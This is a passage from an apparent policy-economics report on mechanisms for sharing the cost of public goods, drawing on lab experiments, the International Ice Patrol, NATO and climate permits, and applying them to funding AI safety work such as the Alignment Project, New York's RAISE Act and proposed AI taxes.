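A levy on advanced chips would be more promising, because the revenue wouldn't depend on anyone's report. But the levy would pay for about four-fifths of the programme, so whoever bore it would bear most of the cost. The reports would help set the right budget but would have little influence on how the cost was shared.

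### Rules that lead to Lindahl shares

Some economists gave up on making honesty the best strategy in all circumstances and looked for rules that would lead the parties, each responding to the others, to the Lindahl outcome. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published a rule whose equilibria are efficient but don't have Lindahl shares. Leonid Hurwicz in 1979 and Mark Walker in 1981 then found rules that produce the Lindahl shares too.

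Walker's rule is the simplest. Each of N parties requests an amount r, which can be negative, and the group buys the total, G. If a unit costs c, party i pays

tᵢ = (c/N + rᵢ₊₂ − rᵢ₊₁) × G

The parties stand in a circle, so the first follows the last. Each party's price per unit starts at an equal share of the unit cost c, then goes up or down depending on the requests of the next two parties. A party's own request doesn't affect its price, so it can't lower that price by pretending not to want safety. Its best option is to adjust its request until the total requested is the amount it wants at that price. When no party wants to change its request, they all want the same total at prices that add up to c, which is a Lindahl equilibrium.

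In the three-player example from earlier, where the Lindahl prices are 4, −2 and 10, the equilibrium requests are −1, 5 and 5. They add up to the efficient 9 units, and the first player's price is 12/3 + 5 − 5 = 4. The rule produces the right outcome from these requests, without anyone having to report what they think the good is worth.

Walker's mechanism is also very sensitive to changes in a single request. If the four actors are ordered A, B, C, F and make requests in billions of dollars, their equilibrium requests are about 4.99, 4.84, 5.09 and 5.09. If State C asked for 6 instead of 5.09, State A's price would rise from 50 cents to $1.41 and its bill from $10bn to $29.5bn. State B, which should pay $5bn, would receive almost $14bn. A designer could reduce these swings by scaling down the differences between requests, but Taesung Kim proved in 1987 that Walker's equilibrium is unstable,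 so parties that start away from it do not tend to reach it.

Kim and Yan Chen each later designed a more stable rule in which every party also predicts the total. Under Kim's rule, a party pays a penalty of half the square of its own error. Under Chen's, it also pays for everyone else's errors, which pushes the group strongly towards equilibrium but can cause ruinous losses before the group gets there. In Van Essen and colleagues' laboratory settings, if all three players mispredict the total by 3 units, the penalties add up to 13.5 under Kim's rule and about 230 under Chen's, compared with a maximum net benefit to the group of 243 from the good.

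### What happened in the laboratory

Van Essen and colleagues gave this three-player problem to 27 groups of students at the University of Arizona, nine for each of the three rules. Each group played 40 rounds. The students knew only their own valuations but could see everyone's past requests and had a calculator that showed how different choices would affect their profit. The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds, after the students had 20 rounds of practice.

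| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible net benefit, before budget imbalances | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Average budget surplus or deficit | 0 | 48 | 971 |
| Players worse off than with no public good | about 30% | about 5% | about 40% |
| Average distance from a player's Lindahl tax | 97 | 30 | 408 |

None of the rules converged on the Lindahl taxes, which were 36, −18 and 90. Kim's rule came closest, but its average error was still nearly as large as the first player's tax. Chen's rule brought the students' requests nearest to equilibrium, but it turned the remaining errors into huge bills. Weaker penalties didn't help much. In additional sessions with the weakest penalties that kept the rule stable in theory, 68% of the budget imbalances were still larger than the greatest possible benefit from the good.

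*Are We There Yet?* (Van Essen and Walker, 2018), by two of the same researchers, reports that none of the 1,080 plays was an equilibrium. Counting budget imbalances as a cost, the average net benefit over all 40 rounds was 101 under Kim's rule and about 79 under Walker's, while Chen's rule produced an average loss of 1,051.

Governments would have more expertise than students and far more at stake. But the experiment was easier than real life because the players' valuations stayed the same for 40 rounds. If each round were an annual budget, governments would need 20 years of practice to do as well as Kim's groups, and their estimates of AI risk would keep changing in the meantime.

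The VCG mechanism has a better record, although people often don't see that honesty is their best strategy. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy 2005) describes an early test in which only 10% of reports were truthful and 13 of the 20 participants never told the truth. When other researchers gave participants a table of payoffs, the share of truthful reports rose to 47%. Healy's own experiment compared five rules, including a version of VCG that never runs a deficit. About half of the decisions under that version were truthful, and the rest were mostly harmless, just as claiming a value of 10 instead of 3 does Paul no harm. VCG was the most efficient of the five, even with its surplus counted as waste. Walker's rule often left participants with less than they had started with.

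### Offers instead of formulas

After these results, Van Essen and Walker wanted a rule that would give tolerable outcomes even when the parties did not reach equilibrium. In *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (2015), each party names the largest amount it would accept and the highest price per unit it would pay. If the prices add up to at least the cost of a unit, the group buys the smallest amount named and divides any excess equally among the parties as a discount. If the prices fall short, it buys nothing.

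The budget always balances, and no party pays more than it offered. A party that makes only offers it is willing to pay can't end up worse off than with no public good, whatever the others do. Any party can also veto the purchase by naming an amount of zero, which Van Essen and Walker compare to Wicksell's insistence on consent.

The Lindahl outcome is an equilibrium of this rule and the only efficient one. In the four-actor example, the actors would reach it by offering 50, 25, 15 and 10 cents and each naming $20bn. But the rule also has many inefficient equilibria. State B could offer only 10 cents and wait for State A to offer 65. At that price State A wants just $15.4bn, so the budget falls to that amount and State B pays $1.5bn instead of $5bn. State B can therefore still pretend to care less about safety, but it has to do so by bargaining hard over its share, and the rule limits how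 much damage this can do.

Van Essen and Walker tried the rule on the same three-player problem with 27 new groups, which averaged a net benefit of 175 out of a possible 243, with no budget imbalances to subtract. Only one of 1,080 outcomes left anyone worse off than with no public good. Nine groups settled into an equilibrium, but always at 6 or 7 units instead of the efficient 9, so none of them reached the Lindahl shares.

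Without an AI safety agreement, however, a state would still have some safety. State B would benefit from the $10bn that State A would spend alone, and it prefers that to paying its Lindahl share. The veto would then protect a free-rider as well as a party facing an unfair bill.

### Matching each other's spending

The parties can also influence one another directly by offering to pay part of what others spend. Chan and Dinelli describe a scheme that Leif Danziger and Adi Schnytzer published in 1991, building on earlier work by Joel Guttman. First, each party announces what fraction of the others' purchases it will pay for. Then each decides how much to buy. These choices can lead to the Lindahl outcome without a central government to set the shares.

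Suppose the four actors offer their Lindahl shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 cents on each dollar that anyone else spends. This produces the billing arrangement described earlier, and all four want a budget of $20bn.

If State B offered only 15 cents, State A would pay 60 cents on each dollar it spent itself and would want a budget of only $16.7bn. But State B's own price depends on the others' offers, so it would still be 25 cents, and State B would still want $20bn. Since nobody else would now want that much, State B would have to do the buying. It would pay 25% of $20bn, the same $5bn as before, so it would gain nothing from its low offer.

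This works only if State A waits for State B to buy first. If State A spent $16.7bn first, State B would owe $2.5bn of that and could raise the budget to $20bn for another $0.8bn, saving $1.7bn. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the other, and the delay could be harmful if AI is advancing quickly. Each party also has to predict how the others will respond to its offer, which is hard if it doesn't know roughly what safety is worth to them.

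Matching also gives participants a reason to inflate their bills. Firm F would recover 90 cents of every dollar it reported as safety spending, so it would gain a lot by relabelling work on its own products as safety work. The other three would need auditors inside the firm, which might be reluctant to admit any sent by a foreign government.

### What governments and firms would have to accept

The VCG mechanism requires parties to trust the organiser. If all four parties reported honestly, the organiser would know that State A's k was 10 and could bill it $10bn instead of $3.07bn. If State A suspected that the organiser would do this, or would use the report to set State A's share of a later budget, it would understate its k. Parties might trust an independent body with fixed rules for one budget, but a treaty's members can usually rewrite its rules.

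The schemes of Walker, Kim and Chen need parties that will pay whatever the formula produces. Few legislatures would approve a payment that could triple because another country changed its request, and no court could force them to. Van Essen and Walker's rule suits governments much better in this respect, because a parliament could approve the maximum payment before its negotiators made an offer. Matching offers could have a ceiling too, though a state would have to keep its promise to subsidise rivals after a change of government.

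Repetition is harder to arrange. Negotiators could hold practice rounds over a few days and count only the last one, but what a state requests when it pays nothing may be a poor guide to what it will do when it has to pay. If every round counted, early mistakes would be expensive.

Collusion would be a danger among so few parties, especially when some are allies or a firm works closely with its home government. Under Walker's rule, State C's larger request would be worth almost $19bn to State B, which could easily reward State C for making it. Under VCG, any two actors could agree to exaggerate their valuations and leave more of the bill to whoever covered the deficit. Van Essen and Walker's rule is safer, since a group can't make outsiders pay more than they offered, but allies could still agree to make low offers and wait. A ban on such agreements would be almost impossible to enforce,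 because allied governments discuss their negotiating positions all the time.

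## Benefit-based cost sharing in practice: ice patrol, NATO and climate

Governments can avoid the problem of false reports by billing each party according to a measurable proxy for its benefit instead of asking it to report that benefit. The International Ice Patrol has used shipping tonnage as its proxy since the 1950s. NATO has no such formula for most of its defence spending, and no treaty has adopted the Lindahl schemes that economists have designed for the climate.

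### Billing governments for iceberg warnings

The Titanic sank in April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. Within two years, the main shipping nations had agreed to share the cost of a US-run patrol that would look for icebergs near Newfoundland and warn ships about them. The warnings are close to a pure public good.

The shares were fixed at first. *The International Ice Patrol* (Khan, 2017) puts Great Britain's share at 30%, those of France, Germany and the United States at 15% each, and the smallest, including Canada's and Denmark's, at 2%. The First World War kept the treaty from coming into force, but the United States ran the patrol in 1915 and 1916.

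Eleven governments later settled on a formula in the *Agreement regarding the Financial Support of the North Atlantic Ice Patrol* (UK Treaty Series, 1956). Each government's share of the cost is

tonnage of its ships crossing the iceberg region / tonnage of all paying governments' ships crossing it

Only crossings between 15 February and 1 July count, and the United States and Canada supply the statistics. A government can exclude a ship that passed south of the ice if it reports the ship's name, tonnage and northernmost position. The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) contained the same rule.

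Cost shares proportional to tonnage are Lindahl shares if a little more patrolling is worth the same to every ton of shipping. The value per ton then cancels out, so the shares can be calculated from tonnage alone, and no government has to state how much it values the warnings.

*Cost Reimbursement for USCG International Ice Patrol Activities* (Armacost, 1995) reports that the patrol cost $3,318,800 in 1992, of which the US share was $454,791, or 13.7%. Norway had the largest bill, $515,676. Five years earlier, when less than a fifth as much Norwegian tonnage crossed the region, it had owed $46,509, a change that a fixed share would not have reflected.

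The formula worked less well at getting beneficiaries to join. Ships from 96 countries benefited between 1987 and 1992, but no more than 20 governments had agreed to pay. The 19 that remained in 1992 accounted for about 53% of the benefiting tonnage and divided the whole cost among themselves. US ships made up 7.3% of all benefiting tonnage, but the US share of the cost was nearly twice that because the other countries didn't pay.

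Liberia had the most tonnage of any country in 1992, about 14% of the total, and paid nothing towards the ice patrol. It stopped paying its bills from the 1987 season and left the agreement after the 1990 season. The formula charges the country where a ship is registered, and many ships on Liberia's register belong to foreign owners. Tonnage may therefore be a good measure of what iceberg warnings are worth to ships but a poor guide to which government cares about them.

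Payment was uneven even among the members. Ten countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, paid in full for every season from 1985 to 1989. Panama paid about two-thirds of what it owed, and Israel had paid for only one season since 1982, that of 1991. By the time Armacost was writing, the United States had borne $993,000 of the cost for 1989 instead of its share of $254,000.

The tonnage statistics were also imperfect. In the figures Armacost reproduces, Lebanon has 18.8 million tons in 1987 and none in any later year, while Liberia's tonnage jumps from 6.6 million in 1987 to 24.9 million in 1988. Somebody almost certainly entered Liberian ships under Lebanon, which wasn't a member. With those ships included, Liberia would have owed about $437,000 for 1987 instead of the $140,000 it was billed and didn't pay, and everyone else's bill was about 23% too high.

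### How the ice patrol is funded now

The current SOLAS rule, in effect since the 2002 season, divides a paying government's tonnage by the tonnage of all ships that cross the region, including those of countries that don't pay. It averages tonnage and costs over three years and includes both Canadian and U.S. costs.

Under the old formula, the members covered the free-riders' share. With the new denominator, each member pays only for its own ships, and the two countries that run the service have to cover the rest. With the 1992 figures, Norway's bill would fall from $516,000 to about $274,000, while the United States' would rise from $455,000 to about $1.8m.

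The four-actor example shows the same choice. Suppose State B stays out and the programme still costs $20bn. Under the old formula, the other three would split State B's $5bn in proportion to their own shares, and State A's bill would rise from $10bn to $13.3bn. Under the new one, they would pay their usual $10bn, $3bn and $2bn, and whoever ran the programme would have to find the missing $5bn.

Khan notes that governments have no legal duty to contribute, and suggests that solidarity has kept the membership stable because a country that left would increase the burden on the rest. That explanation fits the old formula better than the new one. The U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol* page lists 17 contributing governments as of 2007, including the United States. Khan gives the same number ten years later, though the accompanying list has only 16 names. The State Department bills the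 governments, and under *Title 46, Chapter 803* of the U.S. Code, the payments now go towards the Coast Guard's operating expenses. They used to go to the Treasury, so the Coast Guard received none of the money even though it ran the patrol.

The United States has also tried to exclude free-riders. Since January 2017, Title 46 of the U.S. Code has barred the Coast Guard from giving ice patrol data to a foreign ship unless the ship's country made its required payment for the previous year. Khan doubts that this is compatible with SOLAS, which requires ships crossing the region to use the service. Ships from non-paying countries are therefore required to use data that the Coast Guard is not allowed to give them.

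The ban seems hard to put into practice. The International Ice Patrol's report on its 2025 season describes sending daily warnings to "the maritime community" and directs readers to a website with current iceberg charts. Warnings the patrol broadcasts or posts online reach Liberian ships as easily as Norwegian ones. Withholding them would also put crews at risk over a bill their ship's government had failed to pay.

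### Whether tonnage measures benefit

In *Economic Value of the International Ice Patrol*, Pritchett estimates the value of the patrol's iceberg warnings by considering what captains would do without them. A careful captain could look up the farthest south that icebergs had drifted at that time of year and sail around the whole area. On 15 July 1996, this would have added 332 nautical miles to a voyage from northern Europe to New York. For a container ship travelling at 20 knots and costing $1,000 an hour, the detour would have added 16.6 hours and $16,600.

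Pritchett assumes an average detour of 186 miles, which makes the patrol worth $9,300 a voyage. The United States shipped enough tonnage for about 382 such voyages a year, so it gained about $3.6m in total. That was about 5.5 times what it was due to pay, since its share of the patrol's 1994 cost of $4.3m was about $647,000, or $1,700 a voyage.

The estimate is rough because it treats all American cargo as if it travelled in one kind of ship. It also assumes that the old charts would keep ships as safe as the patrol does, which Pritchett admits is a weak assumption. But the United States would lose by paying its share only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

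The calculation also shows that tonnage is an imperfect measure of benefit. Pritchett estimates that a 200-mile detour at 16 knots would cost a slower bulk carrier $6,250, at about $500 an hour, while the container ship would lose $10,000. The benefit also depends on the route, the date and the number of people on board, none of which tonnage measures. But a government has little reason to fight over these differences when it pays less than $2,000 per voyage.

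Pritchett measures the value of having the patrol at all, whereas Lindahl shares depend on the value of a little more of it. The 2025 season shows why the difference matters. With no aircraft available, the patrol relied almost entirely on satellites, which had trouble detecting icebergs less than 20 metres long, so staff widened the safety margins around known icebergs. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the danger zone farther south and east than necessary. Ships may therefore have taken longer routes to avoid water that had no icebergs.

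The ice patrol's tonnage formula produces something close to Lindahl's shares, but it only divides the costs that the United States and Canada report. It doesn't set the amount of patrolling, so shipping nations can't use it to choose more flights, even though they might have gained from paying for them. Under Lindahl's procedure, the nations would agree on the shares and the budget together.

### NATO without a formula

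NATO members also share a common protection, but each decides how much to spend on its own forces. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argues that the larger members spent a higher percentage of their income on defence because they valued the alliance's defence more and kept spending after smaller allies had stopped. This is the voluntary outcome from the four-actor example, in which State A pays for everything.

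Olson and Zeckhauser used national income as a proxy for the value each ally placed on defence, so if burdens matched benefits, allies of every size would spend about the same percentage of their income on it. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 allies, those with larger economies tended to spend a higher percentage. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and a correlation that high would be unlikely to arise by chance.

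Some countries didn't fit the pattern. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, the second-highest percentage, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The American military budget surely also served purposes unrelated to the alliance, so the correlation probably exaggerates how much the United States was paying to protect its allies.

A better test comes from NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. The allies divided this cost by negotiated percentages, so each paid only part of the price of any addition. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 give these shares of the totals for all 14 allies:

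| | National income | Military budgets | Infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

For infrastructure the pattern is reversed, with smaller allies spending a higher percentage of their income than larger ones (rank correlation −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser attribute this mainly to the sharing rule, under which each ally pays a fixed percentage of the costs. A small country that pays its share of one more pipeline also gets the other allies' contributions, much as Firm F does when the others match its spending.

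The two arrangements also differed in more than the rule. The facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, and building them brought in foreign currency. Some smaller allies therefore had private reasons to pay, and infrastructure was such a small part of the defence bill that a generous share cost them little. If income is a fair measure of benefit, neither arrangement produced Lindahl shares, because the United States paid too little for infrastructure and too much under the other arrangement.

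Olson and Zeckhauser recommend extending this kind of cost sharing. They mention a similar proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling to fix each ally's share and leave total spending open. This would produce an efficient level of spending only if the shares matched what additional defence was worth to each ally. Olson and Zeckhauser use benefit-based shares only as a standard of comparison, and don't argue that such shares would be fair.

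They also explain why such a deal is hard to reach after an alliance exists. Allies usually promise each other protection in a treaty without agreeing on who will pay for it. Once a large country has signed, it can no longer threaten to leave a small one undefended, so it loses its best means of getting the small one to contribute more. States that want to share the cost of AI safety would have the same reason to agree on shares before promising each other access to tests or security tools.

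Setting shares in advance isn't enough if nobody enforces them. The United Nations bills its members by a formula, and Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1961 countries with larger economies tended to pay more of what they owed, or even exceed it (the correlation across 97 members was 0.40). Small members were therefore free-riding under a formula as well as under voluntary contributions, much as some members of the ice patrol did.

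### Testing for Lindahl behaviour

Comparing spending with income can't show how allies make their decisions, so Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?*, looked at how each ally's military spending changed with circumstances. An ally acting voluntarily would respond to what the others spent, while one following Lindahl's rule would respond to its share of the cost, so the two kinds of behaviour lead to different equations for military spending.

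Sandler and Murdoch estimated both sets of equations for ten allies from 1956 to 1987. The evidence supported voluntary behaviour for five of them and Lindahl behaviour for none. For all ten, the voluntary model worked better when it allowed military spending to bring private benefits as well as shared ones, as Portugal's did in Angola.

This method infers what defence is worth to an ally from what the ally spends, so it needs no proxy for benefit. The result therefore describes how allies behave, not whether their shares are fair. An ally could happen to pay its Lindahl share without following Lindahl's rule.

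In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu (2014) compared each ally's burden with its benefit. They measured burden by the ally's share of NATO's military spending, and benefit by its shares of the alliance's economic output, population and exposed borders. Output and population represent the wealth and people that NATO protects, and exposed borders represent how open a country is to attack. Sandler and Shimizu found no match between burdens and benefits after 2002.

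The mismatch could mean that allies weren't paying according to benefit, or that the index was a poor measure of benefit. A long border matters more when the neighbour is Russia, and a country worried mainly about terrorism may care little about borders. Giving exposed borders more weight would raise the estimated benefit to Norway or Turkey and lower it for Belgium. The ice patrol avoids this argument because its members have agreed on a single measure of benefit.

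NATO's more recent spending targets aren't based on benefit either. In 2014 the allies agreed to aim for 2% of GDP, and in 2025 they raised the target to 5% by 2035, including 1.5% for related items such as infrastructure. A flat percentage of income would match Lindahl shares only if defence were worth the same fraction of income to every ally, which seems unlikely for countries as differently placed as Poland and Portugal. Each ally still pays the full cost of its own forces, so a government that misses the target saves money at the others' expense.

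### Lindahl permits for the climate

Climate economists have designed schemes with Lindahl prices built in. The best-known uses tradable permits. A treaty fixes total emissions and gives each country some permits. A country that emits less than its permits allow can sell the spare ones, and a country that emits more can buy extra. The initial distribution determines who pays whom, so it can divide costs as Lindahl shares would.

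Suppose a northern and a southern country each emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Each tonne does $60 of harm to the North and $20 to the South, so the efficient permit price is $80. At that price, the North cuts 2 billion tonnes and the South, which can cut emissions more cheaply, cuts 4 billion. The North suffers three-quarters of the harm, so its Lindahl share of the 6 billion tonnes cut is 4.5 billion, and the South's is 1.5 billion.

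A treaty could produce these shares by giving each country permits equal to its current emissions minus its Lindahl share of the cut. The North would get 5.5 billion permits and the South 8.5 billion. The North would still emit 8 billion tonnes, so it would buy 2.5 billion permits from the South for $200bn. The North would thus pay for most of the cut, though most of it would take place in the South.

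The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that each country's cost of cutting another tonne rises steadily from zero. The figures are annual gains in billions of dollars compared with making no cuts.

| Arrangement | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cuts | 105 | 40 |
| Lindahl permits | 80 | 160 |
| Same, with 0.5 billion permits moved to the North | 120 | 120 |
| Tax on emissions, with compensation for harm | 480 | −240 |

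Both countries gain from Lindahl permits compared with no cuts, but the North would do better if each country chose its own cuts. The North would therefore lose by joining, a problem that also arose with the four actors. Moving half a billion permits, worth $40bn, from the South to the North gives both a reason to sign. A tax with refunds could do the same. Each country would pay $80 for every tonne it emitted and get back $80 for every permit it would have received.

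In this example, moving permits between countries changes who pays but not the efficient total. That isn't true in general. Chichilnisky, Heal and Starrett (2000) showed in *Equity and Efficiency in Environmental Markets* that when permits control a public good, only some ways of distributing a given total lead to an efficient result. Permits are worth money, so giving a country more of them makes it richer, and a richer country may be willing to pay more for a stable climate. The previously efficient total may then be too high or too low. Negotiators therefore can't safely settle the total first and argue about fairness afterwards, as they could if permits covered an ordinary private good.

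The last row of the table uses the arrangement that Kallio and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which countries pay a tax on their own emissions and receive compensation for all countries' emissions. The tax is $80 a tonne, of which the North receives $60 and the South $20. The cuts are the same as with permits, but the South pays the North $200bn a year instead of receiving that amount. Switching from a right to pollute to a right to a clean atmosphere therefore shifts $400bn a year from the South to the North, which exceeds the whole gain from cooperating.

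Uncertainty about the harm complicates both designs. Countries could agree in advance on a separate price and set of shares for each possible finding. If scientists later concluded that a tonne did $60 of harm to the South instead of $20, the permit price would rise to $120 and the two countries would split the cut equally. But until then the countries would have to choose their emissions without knowing the answer, and they might disagree about how likely each finding was.

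### Why no climate treaty uses Lindahl shares

Groot and Swart estimate that almost all countries would prefer the Lindahl outcome to the voluntary one, so a lack of mutual gains is probably not the main obstacle. The problem is that nobody can observe the $60 and the $20. Ports record ships, and governments can estimate emissions fairly well, but estimates of the harm that a tonne of emissions does to one country depend on models of the economy and the weather decades ahead. Economists have disagreed even about whether emissions harm Canada and Russia on balance. A country that expected to pay by this measure would have a strong incentive to promote the model that gave it the lowest figure.

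The 1992 United Nations climate convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which is closer to the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles than to the benefit principle. Poor countries would have been unlikely to accept the benefit principle, because it can make the victims of pollution pay. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and no formula divides the cost.

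The payments would also be enormous. Few legislatures would send another country $200bn a year on the basis of an economic model, especially if that country was a rival.

### What made the ice patrol's formula workable

The ice patrol used a proxy that was easy to observe and hard to manipulate. Customs officials in American and Canadian ports recorded the ships, so most members had no control over the figures that determined their bills. A government could cut its bill only by claiming an exception for a particular voyage or by having fewer ships cross, and the 1992 charge of about 4 cents a ton was far too small to change anyone's route.

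Members also tolerated the formula's faults because the ice patrol cost them little. They paid almost twice their proper share, but even Norway's bill was only about half a million dollars. The United States could cover what Liberia and Panama failed to pay, and it probably would have run some kind of patrol for its own ships anyway.

The members also largely agreed that icebergs were a danger to ships, and the patrol could count how many drifted into the shipping lanes (250 in 2025). Nobody had caused the icebergs, so no member could argue that another should pay for creating the problem. NATO also had visible proxies for benefit, but its costs were far too large for allies to ignore errors in a formula. Climate policy is expensive too, and there is no agreed measure of who benefits from it.

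AI safety lacks all three of the ice patrol's advantages, at least for a programme as large as the one in the four-actor example. That programme's $20bn budget is about 6,000 times the patrol's 1992 cost. States and firms disagree widely about the risk, and some of them are creating it. No official record shows how much each would benefit from another dollar of safety work, though negotiators could try substitutes such as national income or computing power.

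Some kinds of safety work could cost much less. A shared system for reporting AI incidents might cost a few million dollars a year, and a government that dismissed the risk of extinction could still want to know about failures in other countries. Members might then accept a crude formula for splitting the cost, as shipping nations did for the ice patrol. But the patrol can look for icebergs itself, while an incident system would rely on firms to report their own failures, which they might hide to protect their reputations.

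## Cost-sharing formulas for AI safety, tested against the benchmark

As of late 2026, most joint spending on AI safety follows no formula. Partners in research programmes give what they choose, and governments pay for their own institutes. New York has passed a law to bill large AI developers in "pro rata" shares. Politicians and researchers have also proposed taxes on AI firms and minimum amounts of computing power for safety research.

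### Pooled money without a formula

The Alignment Project is an international fund for alignment research run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It started in July 2025 with more than £15m. Its first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropists, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined later, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new total at £27m. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects.

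OpenAI gave £5.6m, about 21% of the total. According to OpenAI, the money doesn't influence which projects win and only pays for more projects that the fund has already vetted. This makes the grant a nearly pure contribution to a public good, because OpenAI can't direct it towards its own problems and any developer can use what the researchers publish. Nobody has estimated what that research is worth to each partner, so there is no way to tell whether 21% is above or below OpenAI's Lindahl share.

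Some of the support isn't money. The UK government invited partners to offer grants, cloud computing or venture capital, and AWS offered up to £5m in computing credits. A formula would have to express all of these in the same unit. Credits cost AWS less than their face value if the servers would otherwise stand idle, and venture capital may earn the investor a profit.

Voluntary funding is also hard to plan around. AISI first said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

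Governments also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It connects institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AISI, 2026). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator when it changed its name. The network doesn't appear to have a rule for dividing costs. Its members contribute mainly by doing work and comparing results, so a government with a small institute can still learn from the large ones.

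A supervisory body would need a firmer cost-sharing arrangement. Stanciuc reports that the 21-country call in September asked UN members to consider a new organisation that would set standards and verify compliance. The signatories also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations, which would probably require richer members to pay for poorer ones. The choice of formula would matter even more if the organisation started without the United States and China. The signatories have plenty of national income, but most leading AI developers are elsewhere, so a charge on AI revenue would raise little.

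### New York's pro rata bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closest to a cost-sharing formula in law. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was at least $500m in the previous year must also pay for the office.

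*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of running the scheme, starting on 1 January 2027, but doesn't define "pro rata". Suppose the office costs $10m a year and five developers qualify, four with revenue of $24bn each and one with $4bn. In proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay $0.4m and the others $2.4m each. If the state divided the bill equally, each would pay $2m, five times the smallest developer's revenue-based share.

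In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Charging them in proportion to risk would fit that aim, but the office would first need a way to measure each developer's risk. The office's costs are probably small enough that a crude formula would do, as tonnage did for the ice patrol. The charge pays only for oversight, though, not for research that would make models safer, and people outside New York who benefit from the oversight pay nothing.

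The threshold is also unfair, because a developer with revenue of $499m pays nothing even if its model is as dangerous as a larger rival's. The law may not survive in its present form. DWT warns that it could become a prime target for the federal government's campaign against state AI laws.

### Taxes on AI firms, tokens and chips

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts possible taxes by who would pay them. Data centre operators would pay taxes on electricity, water or computer equipment; AI companies on revenue; and employers on automation. The main aims are to raise public revenue, protect workers and limit the industry's power, rather than to fund safety work.

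The same is true of the best-known bills in Congress. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in the House of Representatives to tax large AI companies on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) their models process, whichever tax is higher. The rates start at 3% of revenue and 2% of token value. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also recommends token taxes as a remedy for AI's economic risks, charged when a company sells the use of a model.

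A government could use similar taxes for safety. A 3% tax on revenue would need about $667bn of taxable sales a year to cover the four-actor example's $20bn budget, but only $33bn to cover a $1bn programme. The House bill's rates also rise automatically with unemployment. A safety levy would do well to copy this feature, with rates that rise with agreed warning signs.

The Trump administration has put the burden on developers without settling on an amount. In July 2026 the president said AI firms would make "a contribution to the people of our country" but gave no details (Chow 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the laboratories had to take responsibility for the risk and that the government wouldn't shield them from liability (Pringle 2026, *Scott Bessent*). Putting the burden on developers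 is close to the polluter-pays principle, but under Lindahl's rule the government would owe a share too, because its citizens would gain from the lower risk.

A tax on chips would be easier to collect than one on revenue, and Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, should fund safety research. The Cato Institute (2026) opposes taxes on chips, power and data centres because AI is an input to other companies' products. Each company would pass the cost on to the next, so the final burden would depend on how many stages a product went through. This objection is strong if the only aim is to raise money, but weaker if the computing itself creates the danger, since a higher price would then discourage harmful computing.

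But dearer computing doesn't always make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which makes a shared disaster less likely. When the developers are identical, a higher price improves safety only if

θ > α/β

Here α is the percentage by which safety rises when a developer uses 1% more computing on it, and β is the same figure for performance. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1%, safety falls by θ%.

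Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax makes a developer halve its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41%, because the less capable system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%, and safety research funded by the tax would have to offset that drop before it could improve the odds overall. Nobody knows θ for the most advanced models.

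Spending the revenue on subsidies can backfire too. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the developer no longer has to hurry, but a small subsidy may only intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes things worse.

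### Minimum shares of computing power

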